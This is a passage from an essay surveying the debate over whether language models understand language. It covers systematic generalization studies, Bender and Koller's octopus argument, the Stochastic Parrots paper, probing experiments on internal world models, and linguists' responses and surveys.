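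Lake and Baroni had suggested, as one remedy, training a network on many small languages so that it would learn how to learn a new one. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they reported that this worked. They trained a standard transformer with only about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 episodes, each with its own invented grammar, some worked examples and some new commands to interpret. Because the meanings changed between episodes, memorizing them was useless.

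The test used a language that neither the network nor 25 human volunteers had seen. "Dax" meant a red circle, "lug" meant a blue one, "fep" meant "repeat the preceding item three times", and "kiki" reversed the order of what came before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" meant a blue circle followed by a red one. People gave exactly the right answer 80.7 percent of the time and the network 82.4 percent. On answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5 percent and the network 77.8 percent. The scores are close partly by design, since the training data included typical human mistakes at about the human rate. When the network gave its single best answer each time, the best of ten training runs got everything right.

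The same method nearly eliminated the old failure with "jump". A standard transformer with ordinary training got 99.27 percent of those commands wrong. The same type of network with the new training got 0.22 percent wrong, without any added rules, variables or other symbolic machinery. The failures of 2017 therefore showed what one kind of training produces, and were not evidence that networks as such cannot generalize systematically.

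Marcus's theory survives in a weaker form. The new training did not help with SCAN's longer action sequences, where the error rate remained 100 percent. Lake and Baroni explain that their method works only when a new episode resembles the training episodes, though the individual commands can differ. The network is therefore still confined to its training space, but that space consists of episodes rather than commands. This limit matters less as the training gets broader, and language models have the broadest training of all. In 2023 Lake and Baroni still thought systematicity might be a problem for GPT-4. But agents that can complete a day's programming work should have no trouble writing a short program to interpret every SCAN command. An agent's network would have to understand the rules to write that program, even if, as a symbolist could object, the program then did the symbolic work.

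### What one bizarre error shows

The symbolic view also explains why Marcus has been unimpressed by improvement. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander described a cycle in which Marcus finds questions that a language model gets absurdly wrong, a bigger model answers them, and Marcus finds new ones. Alexander had given a newer version of GPT-3 six questions that the original failed, and it got four right. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus conceded that the models were improving but saw "zero qualitative change". He wrote that they still had no "cognitive models of the world" and that bigger ones were just parroting more text.

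Marcus's reasoning makes sense if knowledge consists of rules with variables. Anyone who understands death knows that a dead cow stays dead, whoever owns it and however the question is phrased. So when GPT-3 estimated that Sally's dead cow would be alive again in nine months, Marcus could conclude that it did not understand death. A correct answer would have been much weaker evidence that it did understand, because a system without the concept might have copied the answer from similar text. Lake and Baroni reasoned similarly about "turn left". They found it hard to imagine a person who understood the harder command but not the easier one.

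The inference is much weaker for a system whose knowledge comes in degrees, as the gradual improvement on "jump" suggests a network's does. One absurd answer shows that such a system has a gap, but not how large it is. People make systematic mistakes too, and Lake and Baroni's volunteers got about a fifth of the answers wrong in a language with seven words. Marcus's co-author Ernest Davis fairly objected that Alexander's test, which repeated only the failed questions, could not reveal whether the new model had got worse at others. But if every improvement might be richer parroting, no number of correct answers can show that a system has a model of the world. Marcus proposed a bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day, but this would not have settled the question either, since a system can understand a great deal and still fail that often. Evidence from inside the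 networks is more useful than either test.

### What symbols still explain

Some of the researchers who built the hardest tests for networks have changed their view of what the tests prove. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake and the linguist Thomas McCoy, argue that networks now show the abilities that once served as the main evidence for symbols in the mind, such as combining familiar parts in new ways. They report that about 67 percent of the sentences GPT-2 produced had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. If a network can do these things, people's ability to do them no longer proves that people think in symbols.

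They still give symbols a role, using a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr. The aerodynamics of lift explains why birds can fly, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how they do it. In the same way, logic and grammar may describe the problem a mind has to solve, while something more like a network describes how it solves it. One reason to think so is that people only approximate the rules. For instance, both people and language models judge the logic of an argument partly by how believable its conclusion is.

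Some details offer the symbolic view limited support. The successful networks learned from language, mathematics and computer code, which Griffiths and colleagues count as products of symbolic systems. They also note that networks trained on roughly what a child hears and sees do not yet have strong symbolic abilities, and that changes in capitalization or spelling can still make a language model respond unsafely to a dangerous request. They leave open whether the networks have replaced symbols or implemented them.

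McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, found evidence of implementation. A network represents a sentence as a list of numbers. If it simply added up the numbers for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same. In 1990 Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, proposed a way around this. Each word (a filler, *f*) has its own list of numbers and so does each position (a role, *r*). The network multiplies every number in the one by every number in the other, then adds up the resulting tables:

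*W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

The symbol ⊗ stands for that multiplication, and *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the result. Suppose "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Adding the two nouns gives (3, 4) in either order. When each noun is first multiplied by its role, the subject's numbers fill the first column of the table and the object's fill the second, so swapping the nouns swaps the columns.

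Smolensky had proposed his formula as something engineers could build. McCoy and colleagues looked for it in seven language models that nobody had designed to use it. They fitted the formula to each model's internal numbers and replaced those numbers with its output, and the models behaved largely as before. When they moved "clever" from the subject's position to the object's in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The formula even worked for "scientist" as a subject when they had fitted it only to sentences with the word in other positions. This suggests that the models don't use the arrangement Fodor and Pylyshyn had ridiculed, in which John the lover and John the beloved have separate, unconnected units.

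The fit is approximate, and the most detailed analysis covers only one model. Finding symbolic structure in a network's representations also does not prove that the network applies strict rules to that structure. Still, the result supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that systematic behaviour depends on structured representations. The seven models acquired this structure through training, which counts heavily against the expectation that designers would have to build it in.

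## Bender and colleagues: form alone gives no access to meaning

McCoy and colleagues found that language models keep track of who did what to whom. A network could perhaps do that perfectly without understanding what a doctor or a lawyer is. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, is the best-known proponent of this objection. Her main complaint is that the training data contain words but not the things the words are about. If that is the problem, improving the network wouldn't solve it.

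### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argued that exposure to linguistic form alone gives a system "a priori no way to learn meaning". By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as a set of pairs:

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

Here *E* is the set of expressions in a language, and *I* is the set of communicative intents, the purposes for which people use those expressions. Understanding an expression *e* means working out the intent *i* behind it. An expression also has a conventional meaning, which stays the same across uses, but knowing this isn't enough to work out the intent. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to realize that this means putting a hand inside the coat. Conventional meanings and intents both connect words to something outside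 language. A language model's training data contain many expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that the model can't learn which intents go with which expressions.

They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and poses as B. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus, which has never seen a coconut or a rope, replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that on similar occasions. This satisfies A only because A assumes that whoever writes English means something by it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, but the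 octopus has no idea what A is talking about.

Bender and Koller add two cases that are closer to real training. In one, a model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but not on the results of running that code. It must then give a program's output. In the other, a model is trained on English text and, separately, on photographs, with nothing to connect the two. It must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that these tests are unfair, and argue that this is because the training data lacks what the model would need to pass them.

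### A definition and a prediction

The octopus story combines a claim about what counts as understanding with a claim about what the octopus will be unable to do.

*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) observes that the claim about understanding is nearly true by definition. If understanding requires a link to something outside the text, and a system has only text, then good performance is no evidence that it understands. Bender and Koller applied this reasoning to programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any human translations. They wrote that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they would infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

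The claim about performance is riskier. Bender and Koller expected the octopus's messages to diverge eventually from those of someone who knows what the words refer to. They also expected a sufficiently sensitive Turing test, in which a judge tries to identify a machine from written conversation, to expose any system trained only on form. They reasoned that people always have new things to communicate, so the octopus "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". This argument overlooks generalization, which Lake and Baroni's later network achieved in a language it had never seen.

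Bender and Koller also said that the amount of text makes no difference. That may be right about understanding as they define it, but it's wrong about the ability to give useful advice on a bear attack. The octopus overheard two people chatting, while language models are trained on wilderness guides, physics textbooks and many stories about bear attacks. GPT-2 was no more help than the octopus when Bender and Koller tried the question on it, but today's leading models can give sensible written advice on problems of this kind.

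*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) pointed out that the argument alone yields no predictions about tasks that take place entirely in language. It also criticized other researchers for citing Bender and Koller as if they had discovered a particular flaw in current models that a change in training might fix. Their argument is about what is possible in principle, so it can't support that reading.

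The argument also covers fewer systems than people often suppose. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and they exempt models that receive further information, such as labels for how two texts are related. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from photographs or records of interaction. When colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes tests that specify what a program should return, Bender and Koller replied that a learner equipped to interpret these tests would have "partial grounding". Reasoning models now get far more than that, because their training includes running the code they write and checking the results. Strictly speaking, the 2020 argument applies only to base models trained on text alone, which hardly anyone uses as assistants.

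In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, published in May 2026, Bender conceded that models trained on both images and text can meet the 2020 definition in a thin sense. This fits the original paper, in which the model failed to count jumping dogs only because nothing had connected its photographs to its text. The concession is limited, since a photograph can help a model connect the word "dog" to a dog but reveals little about why anyone would mention the dog.

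### Costs, data and one sentence about parrots

Bender is best known for the phrase "stochastic parrots", from the following year. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether language models can be too big, and most of their answer has nothing to do with the philosophy of meaning.

They began with the environment, citing a study which estimated that training a translation model, together with an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, to suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi, the local language.

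They then argued that a huge collection of web text needn't be diverse. The developers of GPT-2 gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men. Filtering can reduce diversity further. One large dataset left out every page containing any of about 400 banned words, which removed pornography but also much of what LGBTQ people had written for one another. Models trained on such data pick up its prejudices. BERT, a Google model from 2018, associated mentions of disability with more negative words. Bender and colleagues recommended that developers collect only as much text as they can afford to document.

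Their last group of risks comes from people trusting fluent text too much. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation program turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Extremists could use a model to fill their message boards with fake supporters, so that new recruits would feel they were among friends.

Bender and colleagues compared language models to parrots when explaining why people are so easily fooled by them. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to their probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". They argued that no intention to communicate lies behind a model's text, and that the text does not draw on any representation of the world or of what the reader is thinking. In their view it could not, because nothing in the training data involves conveying thoughts to another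 person. As evidence, they cited experiments in which models' scores on tests of understanding fell sharply once researchers removed accidental clues from the questions.

Most of the paper's warnings would stand even if the parrot sentence were false. A model that understood every word could still use a lot of electricity, absorb prejudices and write propaganda. Even the warning about trust depends mainly on the fact that nobody has to be accountable for what a model writes, which remains true when the writing improves.

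People soon used the phrase to mean many different things. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* distinguishes seven claims made with it. One is that models are Markov chains, which is false. Another is that reasoning is a social practice open only to those who can answer for what they say, which no test of ability could refute. The essay argues that critics who lose the argument about one claim can move to another without admitting it. It also notes that the original paper's authors' views have since diverged. A 2025 book by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna calls the models "souped-up autocomplete". The computer scientist Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the original paper, warned the same year against building fully autonomous agents, but credited the models with abilities far beyond parroting.

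Bender now says that "stochastic parrots" was never an empirical hypothesis, but some of Bender's other statements sound like one. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender said in a lecture that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking a model a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. A charitable reading is that training rewards likely text, so truth is a by-product, which is a fair description of a base model but not of a reasoning model.

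Bender was more careful in a public debate in March 2025 with Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender argued that the claim that models understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, and that companies must not hide the data others need to check it. Bubeck didn't think benchmarks showed understanding either, but he thought people could judge it by probing a model in conversation. Bender's point about hidden data is a good one, because outsiders who don't know what a model was trained on can't easily tell insight from recall.

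### Can words alone carry meaning?

The most direct reply to the octopus argument is that text is connected to the world. What people write about ropes and coconuts depends partly on how ropes and coconuts behave, so their writing contains information about that behaviour. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) holds that a model could in principle master language from text much as a person does, though it grants that no language model can, by itself, act on instructions in the physical world.

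*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines a more exact version of this reply. The dots on a map represent cities partly because they are arranged as the cities are, and a model's representations of words might similarly be arranged as things in the world are. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews some evidence for this. Researchers mapped the representations of words in text-trained models onto the representations of images in vision models, accurately enough to find the right visual concept from the word alone. If they use known pairs of words and pictures to fit such a mapping, they supply some of the connection between words and the world themselves. But a few pairs would be useless unless training on text had already given the words roughly the right arrangement. An octopus with representations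 like these could be shown a few objects and work out the names of many others.

How much a learner can recover in this way depends on the language. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) analyzes this mathematically, using assertions, which are statements in a program that two expressions have the same value. If expressions have the same value wherever they occur, a learner can use assertions to work out which ones are equivalent. If their values vary with context, as they do in English, no algorithm can do this in some cases. This means that success can't be guaranteed, but it doesn't show that a learner would usually fail, and people don't understand one another perfectly either.

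A different reply disputes the definition. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) denies that a word's reference determines its meaning. "Unicorn" means something although there are no unicorns, and a person can understand both "the morning star" and "the evening star" without knowing that both are Venus. According to conceptual-role theories, a word's meaning lies largely in how its concept relates to other concepts. A coconut, for example, is a fruit with a hard shell that grows on palms, and text is full of such relations. Christopher Manning, who criticized Chomsky's 2023 essay, holds a similar view. *uncle noam got it wrong in new york* (2023) quotes a magazine profile of Bender in which Manning called the view that meaning requires referents "a narrow position".

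Bender and Koller had anticipated this and answered that relations between expressions are just more form, and that equating them with meaning ignores what language is for. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) sensibly concludes that the verdict depends on the theory of meaning. A text-trained model's representations are meaningless if meaning is only reference, but they can have some meaning if it also includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the way a word presents the thing it refers to. Experiments on language models will not settle which theory is right.

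It is also doubtful that the octopus's words fail to refer. The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because the word's reference came from the community he learned it from. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) applies this to machines. The strings in a model's training data have a history that leads back to the things people were writing about, and the model's words may inherit their reference from it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) objects that Putnam also required speakers to intend to refer to the same things as everyone else, and it is unclear whether a model can have such intentions. Even if the octopus does refer to coconuts, it might still be unable to build a catapult.

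Some defenders of the models have compared them to Deafblind people, who learn a language without sight or hearing. Bender and Katz (2026) reject the comparison as dehumanizing. It's also a poor one, since Deafblind people can touch things and live among other people.

### Looking for the world inside the network

The 2021 paper claimed that a model's text could not be grounded in any model of the world, and this is the part of its argument that experiments can test most directly. A classic test used the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs and turn over their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on millions of game transcripts. Each transcript listed only the squares played, in order. Nobody told the network the rules, or that there was a board, but it learned to continue games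 with legal moves almost every time.

Li and colleagues then trained a second network, called a probe, to read the position of the discs from the first network's internal numbers, and it was right about nearly every square. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so they also changed the internal numbers until the probe read one disc as having the opposite colour. When the network continued from there, it mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that board. The network had evidently built something like a board and used it to choose moves. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network recorded each disc as "mine" or "theirs" rather than as black or white, which made the discs much easier to read and to change.

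Othello-GPT was in much the same situation as the octopus. It had access only to lists of moves, and it reconstructed the board because this helped it predict the next move. But Othello is very simple, and the list of moves completely determines the board position, whereas ordinary text leaves out almost everything about the world it describes.

Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar experiment on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The researchers found that a pattern representing Texas became active while the model was producing its answer, although the question didn't mention Texas. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A system that had merely stored "Austin" as a likely word after "Dallas" wouldn't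 have responded that way. But the model's training had included much more than text prediction, so the experiment can't show which part of the training was responsible. McCoy and colleagues' 2026 experiment with the clever doctor is similar, but concerns a situation described in the prompt instead of a stored fact.

A less favorable result comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits. It learned to predict the planets' positions accurately. But when they trained it further to give the force acting on each planet, the forces followed strange laws that changed from one sample of solar systems to the next, rather than Newton's law of gravitation. The network had apparently found shortcuts good enough for predicting orbits. Contrary to the 2021 paper, text-trained networks can build models of what their data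 describe, but accurate predictions don't guarantee that they have.

None of these experiments shows that a network intends to communicate anything, and communicative intent is central to Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. Yet they defined understanding as recovering someone else's intent, and they allowed that intents can be about abstract worlds, such as computer file systems. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete last year's backups, and it finds and deletes the right files. It has worked out from the words what the user wanted, and the files are not words in a training text. A critic can still deny that the agent understood the request, but would have to add a requirement that the 2020 definition of understanding does not contain, such as consciousness or being answerable for one's words.

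## Linguists and cognitive scientists who expected or accepted the models' success

Many linguists and cognitive scientists never shared the premises of Chomsky, Marcus and Bender, who became their fields' best-known commentators on language models. Some had argued for decades that people learn language from examples, using abilities that also serve other purposes. If that is true, it isn't very surprising that a network can learn a language from text, though almost nobody foresaw how well it would work.

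### Connectionists and usage-based linguists

Several pioneers of neural networks came from psychology or linguistics. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who built the past-tense network, were psychologists. Geoffrey Hinton took a first degree in experimental psychology, and Jeffrey Elman had a doctorate in linguistics. Their networks learned from examples, without anyone giving them rules. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, quote two reasons Elman gave in 1990 for training networks to predict the next word. The task required few assumptions about special knowledge, and listeners also often anticipate what comes next.

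Usage-based linguists reached a similar view by studying languages and children. Adele Goldberg, Morten Christiansen and others hold that a grammar is a large stock of patterns that speakers build up from the utterances they hear, using general abilities such as noticing similarities and tracking how often things occur.

An older idea supported the same view. In 1954 the linguist Zellig Harris suggested that words appearing in similar contexts tend to have related meanings. According to Millière, Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais used this idea in 1997 to argue against nativism. Their program represented each word as a list of numbers based on the passages in which it appeared. Each new passage also slightly changed the numbers for words it didn't contain, which they thought might explain how children's vocabularies grow so quickly.

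In 1979 Steven Pinker argued that a learner relying on the contexts in which words appear would get grammar badly wrong. After hearing that people "must fish", "eat fish" and "eat rabbits", it would conclude that they "must rabbits". In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Ben Ambridge, who studies how children acquire language, calls language models an "existence proof" that a learner can avoid such mistakes without starting from abstract rules and categories. Ambridge would uninvent the models if he could, and he grants that they need implausible amounts of text.

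Connectionists and usage-based linguists didn't really predict ChatGPT. Unlike their opponents, they had a theory that allowed for such a success, but they didn't know when it would come or how much text it would take. Nick Chater, a frequent co-author of Christiansen's, wrote with a colleague in 2006 that connectionist simulations of language learning "often scale poorly". In 2011 Hinton and two colleagues presented one of the best language models of the time. Its output included the phrase "consistent street forests", and they praised it for usually balancing its parentheses. Futrell and Mahowald recall that the progress since then surprised virtually everyone in the field.

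### Did the models refute Chomsky?

Steven Piantadosi made the boldest claim in his 2023 paper "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language". The generative tradition had held that learners need innate grammatical principles and that probabilities reveal little about grammar. Piantadosi concluded that the tradition's core assumptions were wrong, because the only machines that use language well have no built-in grammar, work with probabilities, and were developed with little help from generative theory. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes the view of language that goes with this argument, in which a language is like a financial market or an ant colony, whose behaviour emerges from a vast number of interactions and not from a few simple principles. If so, the short, elegant theory of grammar that some linguists look for may not exist.

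In *Language Models Model Language* (2025), Łukasz Borchmann, a researcher at the data company Snowflake, builds on the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything that people say and write. Mańczak thought linguists should test their analyses as chemists do. Chemists know that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen because they can make it from them. He complained that generative linguists, by contrast, had never written a complete grammar of any language. Borchmann argues that language models finally pass this test. But unlike chemists, who know what they make water from, developers can produce fluent text without being able to list the patterns their network uses, so they lack the analysis that the synthesis was meant to confirm.

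Kodner and colleagues base the best-known reply to Piantadosi on that gap. They argue that a scientific theory has to provide explanations people can interpret, which a working model doesn't do. They think language models reveal about as much about the human mind as aeroplanes do about how birds fly. They add that nobody can tell whether a model matches human abilities without first describing those abilities, which is what linguistic theory is for. The use of minimal pairs to test models supports this last point.

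Jon Rawski and Lucie Baumont replied that neural networks can approximate almost any pattern, so their success with language is uninformative. Futrell and Mahowald liken this argument to a familiar complaint about Ptolemy's astronomy. Ptolemy explained the planets' paths with circles moving on circles, called epicycles. Enough epicycles can reproduce any path, so a good fit doesn't show why the planets move as they do.

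The comparison leaves out the fact that networks learn some patterns more easily than others. A transformer can in principle work out whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s. But changing any digit reverses the answer, and even a small change to the weights that compute it makes them fail, so training seldom finds them. People also struggle with such patterns, for example when working out whether someone who is "not not not not not not wearing a tie" is wearing one, and human languages mostly avoid them. How easily a network learns a pattern can therefore be informative, unlike the fit of an epicycle.

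"Refute" is still too strong, since children may need innate principles to learn from the much smaller amount of language they hear.

### Form and function

Some of the disagreement comes from using "language" for two different things. In a paper that first circulated in 2023, Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguished formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns (such as which noun a verb agrees with), from functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. Functional competence also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people want.

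The division rests partly on evidence from the brain. The regions that process language are largely distinct from those people use for reasoning, and some people who lose most of their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic. A system could therefore have one kind of competence without much of the other. Mahowald and colleagues thought this was true of the models they examined, which had excellent grammar but were unreliable at reasoning.

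Distinguishing a model's grasp of grammar from its ability to reason helps with several of the disputes. GPT-3's mistake about Sally's dead cow was a failure of reasoning and didn't show that the model lacked grammar. Likewise, a fluent answer is poor evidence of sound reasoning. Chomsky's 2023 essay confused the two when it moved from ChatGPT's moral evasions to its "linguistic incompetence".

Later progress roughly fits the distinction between formal and functional competence. Futrell and Mahowald note that models mastered form well before their recent gains in reasoning and long conversations. But the distinction sets no limit on functional competence, so it doesn't support the claim that models will never reason well.

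### A middle position and 25 replies

Futrell and Mahowald's article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints major articles with responses from other researchers. The article features two invented friends, Norm, a theoretical linguist, and Claudette, an engineer who wants to build machines that talk. Futrell and Mahowald reject both the view that Norm can ignore Claudette's machines and the view that they have made his work worthless.

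Futrell and Mahowald draw on research into vision to argue against ignoring language models. In 1959 neuroscientists discovered that cells at an early stage of visual processing respond to edges. Decades later, neural networks built to recognize objects in photographs also developed edge detectors, and their later layers resembled later stages of vision in primates. One explanation is that a hard problem, with many requirements to meet at once, has few good solutions, so different systems tend to arrive at similar ones, whereas an easy problem, such as sorting a list of numbers, has many good solutions. Futrell and Mahowald think language is hard enough for brains and networks to have some solutions in common.

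They defend linguistic theory with an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Aliens who predicted people's behaviour by calculating the movements of their atoms might correctly predict that someone will walk into a café, but they would miss the simple explanation that the person wants coffee. A linguist who described a network only by its weights would similarly miss the concept of a grammatical subject. The concept can be useful even if nothing in the network corresponds to it exactly. In one study, a model represented the subjects of passive sentences as less subject-like than those of active sentences with an object. This fits the view, long held by many usage-based linguists, that grammatical categories have fuzzy edges.

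The article drew 25 commentaries. The table below groups them roughly, based mainly on Futrell and Mahowald's replies, though several would fit in more than one row.

| Main point | Commentaries |
|---|---|
| Models learn too differently from people, or learn too little, to be of much use to linguists | 5 |
| Human-like output reveals little about how people learn or process language | 3 |
| Research so far leaves out too much, such as other languages, speech and conversation | 8 |
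| Models can advance the study of language, or fit well with existing theories | 7 |
| The article misdescribes what linguistic theory is about | 2 |

The first group includes Bolhuis and colleagues, who called the models useless for linguistics. Lidz and Howitt, in *LLMs are not children*, argue that formal theory still better explains what human languages are like and how children acquire them. Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz suspected that the article only appeared moderate, and wrote that "Claudette is inviting Norm for dinner, and Norm is on the menu."

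Philip Resnik, a computational linguist, objected that if aliens learned to write perfect English by reading everything ever written, we would have no reason to expect the mechanisms in their heads to match those in ours. Futrell and Mahowald reply that sharks find prey by sensing electricity and dolphins by echolocation, yet dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from studying a shark, if only about which of their assumptions about hunting were wrong. This analogy justifies studying the models, but it also supports much of Resnik's objection, because a shark is a poor model of a dolphin.

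Some of the most useful criticism of the models came from people who had no objection to them in principle. In their commentary, Bjarki Ármannsson and colleagues report a test of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99 percent of the correct sentences and 0.3 percent of the incorrect ones. The best of the models, which dated from 2024, was right 57 percent of the time, and almost all the others did worse than chance. Icelandic children learn the pattern from perhaps 20 million words, while the largest online collection of Icelandic text has about 2.6 billion. Newer models may do better, but the result is a good reason not to draw conclusions about language in general from tests in English.

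Not even all usage-based linguists saw the models as support for their views. In another of the commentaries, Bastian Bunzeck, Elena Lieven and colleagues object that people learn language by interacting, and that counting patterns is only part of this. They cite a study of Finnish and Polish children, who hear verb forms for "you" very often but master the forms for "I" earlier, presumably because they want to talk about themselves. A computer model trained on similar input learned the "you" forms first.

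In their April 2026 response, Futrell and Mahowald accept many of these criticisms but warn against treating the present limits of models, or of research on them, as limits in principle. They call this the As Good As It Gets Assumption. Their historical example is Pinker and Prince's attack on the past-tense network, much of which concerned an odd scheme for coding the sounds of words. The criticism was correct, but the scheme was one team's choice, and later researchers dropped it. Futrell and Mahowald expect similar progress on today's complaints. For instance, developers can train models on speech and on more languages, and agents already have to communicate to finish a task.

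The warning is sensible, and the history of language models supports it, but enthusiasts could also use it to excuse any failure as temporary. Futrell and Mahowald partly guard against this by accepting that a lasting failure to learn some structure from the amount of data a child gets would be informative, though they don't say how long the failure has to last.

In *For robust research, center values, not technology*, Dingemanse and Cuskley raise the separate worry that organizing a field around any new technology will narrow it. Futrell and Mahowald reply that academic and non-profit groups have released models whose training data anyone can inspect.

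### Two arguments for accepting the models

Lupyan, a psychologist, thinks it is settled that models can learn language. A general-purpose network with a simple learning rule and a way of tracking distant words has learned to use language from a large collection of text, and in his view "What counts is use!" Some critics had faulted ChatGPT for failing to draw a linguist's tree diagram of a complicated sentence. Lupyan replies that his five-year-old can't draw one either but speaks very well.

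He also ran an informal experiment inspired by Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". People and GPT-5 tried to write grammatical sentences that were as meaningless as possible, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins", and participants rated the two sets about equally meaningless. The ability to separate grammar from meaning, which Chomsky had used to show the limits of statistics, is therefore no longer unique to people.

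Lupyan's weakest argument is that ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users can't all be mistaking parroting for competence. People have credited chatbots with understanding since the 1960s, when the programs were very crude. Agents that carry out users' requests correctly are better evidence of competence. A generative linguist could accept all of this and still ask whether a model's knowledge resembles a speaker's, because Lupyan uses "language" in a different sense from generative linguists.

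McCoy (2026), in *Not-So-Strange Love*, argues that generative linguists needn't treat neural networks as the enemy. McCoy and colleagues created many artificial languages that obeyed a generative theory of how languages build syllables. They trained a network on these languages, using a method like Lake and Baroni's (2023), to give it a bias toward languages of that kind. An ordinary network needed 20,000 examples to learn a new language's syllables, while the trained network could learn them from 100. It could also learn languages that the theory rules out, but only with far more data, so its bias against them was strong but not absolute.

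This is good evidence that a network can embody a generative theory and benefit from it, but not that commercial models do, which McCoy leaves open. Ideas from neural networks had already inspired Optimality Theory, the generative framework behind the syllable experiment. Even Katzir, one of the models' firmest critics, sees some use for them. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, suggests using models as stand-ins for theories of learning that have little grammar built in, though it finds the help "quite limited" so far.

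### What surveys found

Journals choose commentators partly for variety, so the 25 commentaries are no guide to how many researchers hold each view. Surveys are a better guide, though an imperfect one. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) polled researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with language, in May and June 2022. About half of the 327 respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. They were also evenly split on whether solving the field's problems would require linguistic structure. The sceptics' views were therefore quite common among people who worked with such systems a few months before ChatGPT.

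*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 researchers from several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29 percent agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent. More respondents called ants intelligent than called the models intelligent, and fewer called amoebas intelligent. About 60 percent doubted that future systems using similar technology would be intelligent.

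About 45 percent of the cognitive scientists called current systems intelligent, compared with only about 14 percent of the computational linguists. Some 56 percent of students agreed, compared with 23 percent of senior researchers. Scepticism was therefore not limited to people who studied the mind, and it was stronger among senior researchers, who had built their careers before the models arrived.

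Opinion on understanding seems to have shifted more than opinion on intelligence. In the later survey, only about a third of respondents listed language understanding among the things current systems lacked. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so the size of the change is uncertain. Respondents to the later survey were volunteers, mostly from universities in Europe and North America, and they answered before the large advances of 2025 and 2026. Some of the groups were small. Neither survey measured the views of linguists as a whole, many of whom have never worked with a language model.

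## Telling claims about explanation and impossibility from predictions of performance

A survey respondent who denies that language models are intelligent may expect them to fail at certain tasks, or may think they succeed in a way that has little to do with human thought. A better model can refute the expectation of failure, but it provides little evidence about how people think. Critics' published statements are often ambiguous in the same way, so anyone scoring them must first decide which kind of claim each one makes.

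### Four kinds of claim

Explanatory claims are about what we can or can't learn from models about human language and thought. "ChatGPT doesn't explain how children learn grammar" is an explanatory claim, and it could be true even if ChatGPT wrote flawless English. Evidence against such a claim has to involve people. For example, researchers might discover a mechanism in a model and then find it in human speakers too.

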